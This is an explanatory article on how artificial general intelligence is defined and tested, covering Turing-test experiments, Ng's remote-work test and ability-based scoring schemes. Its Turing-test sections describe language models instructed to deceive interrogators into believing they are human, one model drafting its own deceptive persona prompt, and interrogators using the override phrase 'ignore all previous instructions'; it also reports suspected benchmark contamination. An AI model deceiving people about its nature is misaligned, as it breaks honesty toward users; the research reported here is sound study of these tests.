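# How artificial general intelligence is tested, and why experts disagree about how close it is

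## What AGI means and what a test of it consists of

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans across most or all cognitive tasks. People usually contrast it with narrow AI, such as a chess program that beats every grandmaster but can do nothing else. Several large companies say AGI is their goal, and some governments refer to it in their policies. But researchers have not agreed on a definition of AGI or a test for it. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought AGI was here, and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker NVIDIA, said it had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Anyone checking such a claim must first choose a definition, and that choice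 can determine the result.

### Five definitions

Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about future arms races. He meant systems that rival or surpass the brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace a person in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need one, such as running a mine or planning a battle. He added that such a system need not be conscious. He focused on replacing people because soldiers and engineers need rest, and a country that could do without them would be able to arm much faster.

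The term reached AI researchers by a different route. By Goertzel's account in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book around 2002 on AI with "broad capabilities at the human level and beyond", and the AI researcher Shane Legg suggested the term for the title. Goertzel had dropped his own working title, "Real AI", because narrow AI is real AI too, as he explained in MIRI's interview *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013). In this usage, AGI was the name of a research aim, with no set threshold for a system to meet. Goertzel thinks that no real system will ever be totally general, only more or less so.

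Breadth is also separate from level of ability. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Scientific American, September 2026), Musser compares the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but general.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is close to Gubrud's idea of replacement. It is weaker in that it covers only "most" work, but stronger in that the system has to be better than the people it replaces. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published in April 2026 focus more on the present and less on a future AGI.

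In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that counting accomplishments measures the wrong thing, because having a skill is different from being able to acquire one. Developers can raise a system's skill at a known task to almost any level by building in knowledge of the task or supplying more training data. The score is then little evidence of how the system would handle a task that nobody prepared it for. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency: how much skill a system gains over a range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much practice it had, and how far the tasks depart from that practice. *ARC-AGI Series*, a page from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs Chollet's puzzle tests, builds on this idea and defines AGI as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans. The foundation calls the economic definition a useful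 goal but an incorrect measure of intelligence.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of one well-educated adult, not the combined expertise of all such adults. It scores systems on ten mental abilities drawn from psychology and states that the score measures neither economic value nor physical skill.

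Definitions of AGI now commonly leave out physical skill. *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, a Scientific American article, cites Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, as saying that the definitions lost their connection with the physical world once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection, which excludes Gubrud's examples of a mine and a factory.

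| Definition | What counts | Human comparison | What a tester still has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gubrud | Replacing people in industry and war | The human brain, and whoever does the job now | How well the system must do each job |
| Legg and Goertzel | Breadth of ability | "Human level", with no further detail | How broad is broad enough |
| OpenAI | Paid work | People at their jobs | Whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages, and whether manual work counts |
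| Chollet and ARC Prize | Efficiency of learning | A human learner facing the same new task | Which tasks are really new, and how to count what the learner already knew |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten mental abilities | One well-educated adult | Whether these ten, at equal weight, add up to general intelligence |

### One system, two verdicts

Suppose a company trains a system on the records of nearly every office occupation, including millions of tax returns. The system then outperforms people at accounting, paralegal work, programming, claims handling and similar jobs, which together account for more than half of all wages. Then a government introduces an entirely new kind of tax. A human accountant reads the rules, works through a dozen cases and is competent by the end of the week. The system needs forty thousand worked returns and a new round of training to reach the same standard.

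This system is AGI by OpenAI's definition, because it outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, but not by ARC Prize's, because it learns thousands of times less efficiently than the accountant. Neither definition is a stricter version of the other, since a system that could learn anything as quickly as a bright school-leaver, but had not yet studied anything, would meet ARC Prize's definition without outperforming anybody at a job.

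A defender of the economic definition could reply that paid work keeps changing, so a system unable to learn would soon stop outperforming people at most of it. But this is true only if nobody retrains the system. A company that can afford forty thousand worked tax returns every time the law changes will keep its system ahead, and its customers will not care how. On Chollet's account, though, the company's engineers and data supplied the adaptation. The two sides disagree about whether learning that somebody else has to arrange and pay for counts as the system's own.

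*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) adds a practical objection to definitions based on performance. It argues that because the range of possible tasks is endless, an examiner would need an ever-growing set of them, whereas a definition based on learning has a natural measure, how quickly a system adapts to new tasks. That speed still depends on which new tasks the examiner picks, so measuring it only reduces the problem.

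Definitions of AGI also disagree about real systems. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) checked the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks against five families of definition. Only the family based on task performance supported the claim. Definitions based on learning efficiency, psychological testing or graded levels of capability did not, and the economic family gave no answer because evidence that the systems were replacing labour was lacking. One person did all the scoring, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts are out of date and the disagreement among them is more useful. Aguilera Briones writes that these definitions measure different quantities rather than giving rival estimates of the same one.

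Some scientists conclude that there is nothing to measure. "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural," the psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American. She thinks different problems need different abilities, some of which conflict. Young children, for example, learn fast and flexibly but are poor long-term planners.

### Three kinds of test

Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter summarized some seventy definitions of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Chollet points out that this definition combines skill in achieving goals with the ability to adapt to a wide range of environments. Much of the testing of AGI measures either skill or adaptation, and a further group of tests examines how a system reaches its answers.

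A functional test measures only what a system accomplishes. Examiners could give the imagined office system two hundred tax returns to complete and count how many it gets right. Turing's imitation game, which tests whether a machine can pass as human in conversation, is also a functional test.

An adaptability test measures how efficiently a system learns something new to it. For instance, examiners could invent a tax code and record how many worked examples the system needs before it can apply the code.

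An understanding test checks whether a system uses the intended concept to reach its correct answers. The examiners would take a tax return that the system got right and change the taxpayer's name, which should not affect the answer, then change the number of dependent children, which should. If the system's answer changes with the name, or stays the same when the number of children changes, the system was getting its answers from something other than the tax rules.

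These tests measure different things, and passing one does not mean a machine would pass another. People who pass one test can often pass others, which is why exams work for them. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and has therefore shown an ability that would help with many other things. Chollet argues that this inference fails for a machine whose makers built in the skill. He gives the same answer to the old complaint that critics move the goalposts each time a machine masters something. The critics had treated chess as a sign of general ability, and it turned out to be a bad sign for machines. This answer is fair, but it obliges his side to name a better sign in advance.

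### The parts of a test

Whatever its kind, a test of AGI has five parts, and its designers can change the verdict by changing any of them.

The **task set** is the collection of problems in a test. A test made of two hundred tax returns from salaried employees is very different from one made of two hundred returns from shipping companies, even if both are called "tax competence".

The **human baseline** is the human performance with which a system's score is compared. If accountants get 85% of tax returns right and members of the public get 40%, a system that gets 70% right is above or below the baseline depending on which group took the test. The baseline also depends on how people's results are summarised. ARC Prize (2025) reported that, in a study with hundreds of participants, each task in its benchmark ARC-AGI-2 was solved by at least two people within two attempts. This shows that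 each task is within human reach, but not that any single person could solve them all, and the average participant may have scored well below 100%.

The **scoring rule** turns answers into a number, and the same system can get different scores under different rules. Suppose a tax return has twenty lines, and the office system fills in each line correctly 97% of the time, with independent errors. With credit for each line, it scores 97%. If only a flawless return counts, it scores 0.97²⁰, or about 54%. If it gets two independent attempts at each return and only one must be flawless, it scores 1 − (1 − 0.54)², or about 79%.

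The **harness** is the software around a model that gives it the task, keeps its notes and passes on its actions. According to the AGI Society, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the interactive puzzles of ARC-AGI-3 with a standard harness that treats all developers' models alike, and 99.9% with one that preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next. People disagree about which score reflects the model's own ability.

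The **threshold** is the score at which the test's users agree to call a system "AGI" or "human level". Hendrycks and colleagues put it at 100% of their scale. A threshold can also be proposed with hardly any test specified. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind proposed levels of AGI running from "Emerging" to "Superhuman", but Scientific American noted that their paper left open which tasks to use, how many of them make a system general, and how to make the comparison with humans.

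### Four terms for judging a score

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Like a pupil who has already seen the exam and its answers, a contaminated model may score well and know very little. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* reported that OpenAI had paid for the development of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and had access to the test data while developing o3. The model then solved more than a quarter of the problems. That access raises the suspicion of contamination but does not prove it, and outsiders have trouble ruling it out.

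The usual precaution is a held-out set, meaning test items that the examiners keep private. Private items help less when their general form is public. In the 1960s, a researcher named Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests. New puzzles of the same kind would not have exposed any lack of general ability because, as Chollet puts it, the developer had in effect solved the puzzles and written the solution down as a program. Chollet wants the tasks themselves to be unknown to the developers as well as to the system, which is much harder to arrange than keeping test items private.

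A benchmark is saturated when the best systems all score near the top and it can no longer distinguish between them. *PotARCin* (2026) describes ARC-AGI-1, the first of Chollet's puzzle sets, as nearly saturated. The puzzles' designers have since released two harder successors.

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is named after. The bar exam is a reasonable test for aspiring lawyers because people who pass it can usually do other things a lawyer needs to do. Mitchell told Scientific American that the same can't be assumed of a machine that gets the same score. The problem is more pressing when a test is saturated, because a full score makes people more likely to announce that a machine has the ability. *PotARCin* asks whether a system that solves an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle has acquired the underlying rule as a skill it can reuse in closely related problems.

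### Early proposals

Before large benchmarks existed, researchers and engineers proposed single feats as proof of general intelligence, but none became a standard test. The best known is the coffee test, usually credited to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine must enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. The premise is that coping with an unfamiliar kitchen takes general intelligence, but Chollet counts it as flexibility within one broad domain, household tasks. Goertzel's robot student test requires a machine to enrol at a university, take the same classes as human students and earn a degree, on the assumption that a degree certifies the same thing in a machine as in a person. In 2005 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an employment test, which measures progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. He assumed that the job market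 is a fair sample of human ability, and OpenAI's later definition rests on nearly the same assumption.

The Lovelace test, which Selmer Bringsjord and two colleagues published in 2001, is meant to detect creativity instead. A program passes if it produces something that its designers cannot explain, even with full knowledge of how they built it and time to study it, provided that the result was not a fluke. The test relies on designers normally being able to explain what their programs do. Developers of large neural networks often cannot trace how a system produced even a routine answer, so under a loose reading of the test, systems would now pass without having created anything of interest.

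## The imitation game: passing as human in conversation

The imitation game, now usually called the Turing test, is the oldest functional test of machine intelligence and still the most discussed. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in *Computing machinery and intelligence* (1950) to replace the question of whether machines can think. He distrusted the usual first step of defining "machine" and "think", because if common usage fixed what those words mean, an opinion poll could settle the question, which he thought absurd.

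In the first version of the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to say which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. If the interrogator asks about hair, the man can invent a feminine hairstyle, and if the woman protests that she is the real woman, he can say the same. Turing then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before.

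A machine therefore passes Turing's test if it fools interrogators as often as men do. If men fool them in 30% of games, the machine needs only 30% too. Most later experimenters have skipped the man-and-woman game and had a machine and a person both try to come across as human, often with a pass mark of 50%.

Turing forecast that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this was a prediction, not part of the criterion for passing. The organisers of a 2014 event treated it as the criterion when they announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed. The chatbot posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, and *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this made the judges more tolerant of its weak conversation.

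### Jones and Bergen's experiments

The best evidence that machines can pass as human comes from two cognitive scientists, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, who released their first results in 2025. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), added a longer experiment.

In many earlier experiments, the interrogator talked to one partner and said whether it was human. An interrogator who tends to call everybody human will often pass machines too. Jones and Bergen used a three-party test, in which the interrogator talked to both a person and a machine and had to decide which was the person.

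The participants were 126 undergraduates and 158 workers on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played four rounds as the interrogator and four as the human "witness". The interrogator chatted with the human witness and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then picked which one was human. A typical game had eight messages and lasted about four minutes.

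The machine witnesses were three large language models (GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, and LLaMa-3.1-405B from Meta) and, as a control, ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows hand-written rules. The control was needed because every machine would score 50% if interrogators guessed at random. A language model's 50% is therefore evidence that it can pass as human only if the same interrogators can spot a much weaker program.

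Jones and Bergen also varied the prompt, the written instructions that a model receives before the conversation. In the minimal prompt, they told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human and supplied some background, such as recent news. In the persona prompt, they also told it to act as an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. This prompt had done best of five in a preliminary study.

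The table shows how often interrogators picked each machine as the human.

| Machine witness | Students, 5 minutes | Online workers, 5 minutes | Online workers, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5, persona | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 28% | 42% | – |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, minimal prompt | 26% | 47% | – |
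| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 17% | 25% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

Across both five-minute groups, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it had the persona and 36% of the time when it had only the minimal prompt, which was not significantly better than ELIZA. Some interrogators picked ELIZA because it was rude or sarcastic, which they did not expect of an AI.

### What a score above 50% means

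A score of 50% means that interrogators do no better than chance. Experimenters usually count a machine as passing when its score does not differ significantly from 50%, but the fewer games they run, the less likely they are to detect a difference. Jones and Bergen therefore also tested whether their models scored significantly above 50%, which is harder to show with a small sample. GPT-4.5 with the persona did so in both groups.

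But a score that high is odd, because interrogators would pick a perfect copy of a person only half the time. If they pick GPT-4.5 in 73% of games, something in its messages sets it apart from people, and an interrogator who reversed every verdict would be right 73% of the time. In *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) argue that a machine should never outperform humans on this test, so a score above 50% shows that the experiment was flawed. They complain that Jones and Bergen's participants switched between roles, got no bonus for correct answers, and failed to spot even ELIZA in about a quarter of games.

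Jones and Bergen suggest instead that interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines write, and a machine can fit that idea of a person better than a real person does. Some humans would also be judged human more often than others. They add that their human witnesses might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old.

Judges made this kind of mistake in an experiment in Finland. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a three-party test in Finnish with OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2. In 23 rounds of questioning, the judges gave colloquial Finnish as their reason for thinking that a respondent was human. They were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided six times. The judges had noticed a real difference between the two respondents but drew the wrong conclusion from it. If Finns come to expect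 slang from chatbots, the same model will score lower.

### How much depends on the prompt, the clock and the judge

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score, so the researchers who wrote it arguably deserve half the credit. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs instructions, and that a model without any would fail for the trivial reason that it would admit to being an AI. Bergen does concede, in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, that the models were better at appearing human than at working out what that would take.

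ChatGPT 5.2 seems to have managed to write its own prompt for passing as human. Segersven and Henttonen described their experiment to the model, and it wrote instructions to use incomplete sentences, small hesitations and occasional evasions, and to avoid lists. The researchers added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer. They had predicted that Finnish judges would spot the machine, but of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. The sample is small, so the result is also compatible with judges being right nearly two-thirds of the time. Matching the length of the answers may also have helped the model.

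Temtsin and colleagues suspect that machines have passed because of the five-minute limit. They ran the game with no time limit, using GPT-4-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, and only one of 37 interrogators mistook it for the person. Jones and Bergen tested this suspicion by tripling the time to 15 minutes, with 205 online workers. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead, and both GPT-5 and LLaMa passed. Only LLaMa's results can be compared directly across the two time limits. Its score among online workers fell from 65% to 56%, a drop small enough to be chance. Time alone therefore probably doesn't explain why the two studies' results differ, but finding out would require testing a newer model in Temtsin and colleagues' set-up.

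The length of a test is also a poor measure of how closely judges examine the conversation. The Finnish games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but the average judge asked only five questions. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people tried to tell human group discussions from generated ones, and the length of the discussion made no significant difference.

The rules and incentives matter as well. Rahimov and colleagues gave the same off-the-shelf model two tests. It passed a two-minute chat in which the judge talked to it alone. It failed a five-minute test in which the judge compared it with a person, the judge and that person both earned a bonus if the judge was right, and a quiz had screened out inattentive participants. Because the researchers changed all these conditions at once, it is unclear which change made the model fail.

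### Whether imitation is evidence of intelligence

In Jones and Bergen's summary, Turing argued that if people cannot tell a human from a machine, they have no grounds for calling only the human intelligent. The main objection is that the test rewards imitation and depends on what the judge believes. The persona result supports this objection, because the prompt doubled GPT-4.5's score without making it better at mathematics, law or planning.

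The test can even penalise ability. A machine that answers a hard tax question perfectly in two seconds reveals that it is a machine. In an earlier two-party experiment, Jones and colleagues told GPT-4 in its prompt that it was "pretty bad at math". Turing had imagined interrogators asking about chess and arithmetic, but interrogators in the three-party games tested knowledge or reasoning only 12% of the time and made small talk 61% of the time. Jones and Bergen accept that the test may measure humanlikeness more than intelligence. They deny that simple tricks are enough to pass, because the machine has to seem more human than the real person it is competing against. However, the Finnish judges' record with slang suggests that a simple trick can help a machine a great deal.

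Segersven and Henttonen think passing requires more than the objection implies. To pass as a member of a community, a machine needs much of the knowledge that members normally pick up by taking part. They cite an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a language model got the slang and facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. In their view, the test measures competence in one social world, so passing among Finns would be little evidence that a machine could pass among climbers, and neither result would establish general intelligence.

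Defenders of the test as a measure of general intelligence attribute its problems to short games with amateur judges and players. Rahimov and colleagues want longer games with expert judges, expert human players, and practical tasks such as building a website. A programmer judging the game could ask both witnesses to fix a real bug, and a persona would not help with that. A paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) proposes choosing judges by testing how well they can tell machines from people. Some forecasters already use a long, adversarial Turing test as a criterion for AGI.

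Such a test would surely be harder, but it may not be a better test of AGI. In Jones and Bergen's games, participants who said they knew more about language models were not consistently better at spotting them. The most accurate interrogators typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Expert judges would presumably use these tricks often, and a machine that reacts strangely to gibberish may still be able to do an accountant's job. Passing a long expert test would therefore be strong evidence of general ability, but a machine could fail for reasons that have little to do with that ability.

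### Ng's Turing-AGI test

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, a letter published in January, the computer scientist Andrew Ng (2026) proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" based on remote work. It drops the deception but keeps the interrogator's freedom to ask for anything. The test subject, either a machine or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access and ordinary software such as a web browser and Zoom. A judge designs several days of work without revealing it in advance. In Ng's example, the subject trains as a call-centre operator, then takes calls and receives ongoing feedback. A machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

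This removes the penalty for ability, since a machine no longer has to hide its speed or knowledge. It also deals with a weakness of most benchmarks, including many built from real jobs. Their tasks are fixed in advance, and developers end up tuning their models to those tasks, at least indirectly. Because the subject has to learn the job during the test, Ng's proposal also partly tests adaptability, and the imagined office system that needed forty thousand worked tax returns to learn a new tax would struggle by the second day.

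Ng defines AGI as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, but the pass condition for his test mentions only "the work task" that the judge sets. A machine that handled calls as well as a good operator would pass if the judge set that task, but might fail if the judge asked for a week of bookkeeping. Ng does not say how many judges or jobs a machine would have to face, or who would grade the work. Each trial would also take days and need a skilled professional for comparison, so it would cost far more than a five-minute chat. His letter reports no trial of the test and says only that a competition might be held. He adds that it would be good if every AI system fell short in such a competition, because that would deflate the hype about AGI.

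## Scoring a system against human mental abilities

In Ng's test a judge can set any work, but each trial covers only the job the judge picks. Other researchers have tried to cover human mental ability systematically by listing what people can do and comparing a system with people on each item. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published one such scheme in 2023 and another in March 2026. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues published a score out of 100 based on ten abilities.

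### Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) proposed "Levels of AGI" for rating a system on performance and generality. Performance is how well the system does a task compared with people. Generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches that level of performance, and is rated as either narrow or general.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General systems, September 2023 |
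|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None |
| 4: Exceptional (at first "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | The chess computer Deep Blue | None |
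| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

The percentiles refer to people who have the skill in question. A system's written English, for example, is compared only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. To count as Competent AGI, a system must reach the median of such people on most cognitive tasks. If those tasks include specialist ones, the system must match the median lawyer at law, the median translator at translation, and so on through most fields, which no human can do.

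Morris and colleagues don't always keep to this comparison. They rated DALL-E 2, an image generator, as Expert because its pictures were better than most people could draw. That compares the program with the general public, most of whom draw badly, instead of with people who can draw, as the rule requires.

The levels help sort out some arguments about whether AGI exists. In 2023 the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig claimed that chatbots were already AGI because they could attempt a wide range of tasks. Morris and colleagues place this claim at Emerging AGI, Legg's idea of AGI at Competent and OpenAI's charter definition at Exceptional, so part of the dispute is over which level to call AGI. Some later writers say which level they mean. *From AGI to ASI* (June 2026), for instance, uses "AGI" for Competent AGI and describes current models as superhuman in many respects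 but not yet general enough.

Because Morris and colleagues left the tasks and the pass mark open, the same results can support two ratings. Suppose examiners agree on 200 tasks and a system reaches the median for skilled adults on 130 of them, or 65%. The paper defines the levels by performance on "most" tasks, but it also says that the required share will probably be very high, though short of 100%. The system is Competent AGI if 65% is enough and Emerging AGI if it isn't. It is easier to show that a system has not reached a level, since a critic only has to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. For that reason, Morris and colleagues want a "living" benchmark to which testers keep adding tasks.

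The division into narrow and general is also crude. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticised the scheme for treating generality as all or nothing. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), they grade generality by level, and a system at the fourth level can operate across the majority of human cognitive domains. This sets a threshold of more than half, but someone still has to list the domains.

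### Ten abilities at 10% each

Hendrycks and colleagues use a list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which is named after three psychologists and based on about a century of mental testing. The list replaces the 2023 levels' "wide range" of tasks, which Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* calls vague. Psychologists give many people many tests and look for scores that rise and fall together. If people who do well on one vocabulary test also do well on another, but not necessarily on puzzles with shapes, the psychologists infer that the vocabulary tests share an underlying ability. The theory puts dozens of narrow abilities in the bottom layer, a smaller number of broad abilities above them and general intelligence at the top. Most major intelligence tests now follow this theory.

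The AGI score gives each of ten broad abilities a maximum of 10%. The tasks below are examples from the paper.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a competition problem in algebra | 4% | 10% |
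| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a hidden sorting rule from feedback | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a phone number two days later | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil in one minute | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the shape that matches a rotated one | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0% | 6% |
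| Speed | Copy out a passage within a minute | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Both models scored zero on the memory storage tasks. In one task, the examiner teaches the system an invented cipher and tells it the cipher's name. After 48 hours' worth of other experiences, the examiner opens a new session and asks for a message in that cipher. The system can't use external tools such as internet search. A person with average diligence could do this, but GPT-5 started each session without what it had learned in the previous one.

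Retrieval covers what a system already knows, and includes a check for made-up answers. For example, an examiner might ask what strategy won Napoleon his South African campaign, and the right answer is that he never fought one. To earn the four points for this check, a model must also answer fewer than 5% of questions incorrectly on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Neither model earned any of these points. A successor that cut its error rate from 40% to 6% would also earn none, so the total score can stay the same even when a system improves considerably.

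Chollet regards learning something unfamiliar as the core of intelligence, and this falls mostly under on-the-spot reasoning and memory storage. Because of how the abilities are weighted, a system could score zero on both and still reach 80% overall.

A score of 100% is a higher bar than "a well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that it represents somebody who has mastered everything on the list, not somebody with a college degree. Full marks for spotting patterns require the 90th percentile of the human population, and the science papers require a grade that roughly the top fifth of candidates achieve. The score tables cover only the two models, so a reader can't tell whether 57% is far below an ordinary educated person or fairly close.

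The paper specifies tasks rather than a fixed exam. It suggests existing tests for some tasks and leaves examiners to judge the rest, so two examiners may reach different totals. The lack of a fixed exam makes the score harder for a developer to train towards, but also harder to check.

In August 2026 the project page, by Hendrycks and colleagues, still showed GPT-4 and GPT-5, and no ten-ability scores seem to have been published for 2026 models. The 57% therefore describes a system that OpenAI has since replaced more than once. Anyone using this definition to check Huang's claim about GPT-6 Astra would have to score the model themselves. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a co-author of the paper, disputed Huang's claim, but Forrester complains in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that he argued from a different list of requirements.

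### Averaging or counting the weakest ability

GPT-5's ten scores, as percentages of the maximum, are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30, which average 57. High scores make up for low ones in an average, so the full marks in mathematics offset the zero for memory storage. GPT-5's geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, is zero because no other score can offset a zero when they are multiplied.

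Hendrycks and colleagues are uneasy about averaging the scores. They compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts, which is an argument against averaging. They also warn that a system that scored 90% overall but zero on memory storage would suffer from "amnesia", and they recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a stricter total. He uses a family of means with an adjustable exponent *p*:

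M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

At *p* = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores pull the result down more. The result approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and the lowest of the ten scores as *p* approaches negative infinity. Fourati calculates the mean for every *p* from −1 to 1 and uses the average of the results as his coherence score.

| | *p* = 1 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0 | *p* = −0.5 | *p* = −1 | Coherence score |
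|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

Fourati starts from 58% for GPT-5, one percentage point above the figure that Hendrycks and colleagues now give. His geometric mean is 16% instead of 0% because he replaces each zero with a tiny positive number so that the formula still works. The result depends on the size of that number. If he had used 1%, the mean would have been about 39%.

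He favors the stricter measure because, he argues, abilities depend on one another. Reasoning needs working memory, for example, and learning needs lasting memories. He adds that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, which ranged from about 10% to 18% depending on the version of the model. This is weak support, since percentages on different tests have no common unit and the results would not have been close if the puzzles had been slightly easier.

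The coherence score is also oddly sensitive when one ability scores near zero. If GPT-5 had passed one memory task worth a single point of the total, such as recalling the plot of a short story after two days, its average would have risen from 58% to 59%, but its coherence score would have doubled, from 24% to about 49%. Fourati also finds a large jump when he raises the memory score to 30%, and he takes it as a sign of how much one bottleneck matters. But a score that can double because of one pass-or-fail task is a poor measure of how far a system is from AGI.

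Another difficulty is deciding how finely to divide the abilities. GPT-5 scored 70% for on-the-spot reasoning but zero for one part of it, adaptation, which is the task with the hidden sorting rule. When Fourati applies a geometric mean within that ability, the 70% falls to 19%, or to 5% if all the parts count equally. Seven of GPT-5's ten abilities contain at least one part with a zero. Applying the weakest-part rule strictly at this level would reduce all seven to zero, including its ability to recognise speech, for which it had full marks.

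The geometric mean also gives strange results for people. A deaf lawyer might score zero on auditory processing, which would make her overall score zero, but nobody would conclude that she lacked general intelligence. She reads or signs instead of listening, so her other abilities do compensate.

Developers work around GPT-5's missing memory by putting everything relevant, such as an entire codebase, into the model's input each time. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they are expensive and fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. If the researchers are right, GPT-5's average score overstates its ability. But the zero for memory would be misleading if a system working from its own notes could do a month's work as well as a person who remembers it.

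The choice of mean affects claims about how close a system is to AGI, but not whether it counts as AGI under this definition, because all of these means reach 100% only when all ten scores do. The choice of which scores to include can matter even more. Fourati also applied his formula to 17 ordinary benchmarks, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro got a coherence score of 67%. Those benchmarks didn't test memory from one session to the next, so no zero lowered the score.

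### DeepMind's cognitive framework

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) gives no total score, which avoids having to choose what kind of mean to use. Morris and Legg are among the co-authors, and the paper is partly an attempt to supply the measurements that the 2023 levels lacked. It criticizes earlier efforts, including the ten-ability score, for covering too little of human cognition and lacking robust comparisons with people.

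This framework also has ten headings, called faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

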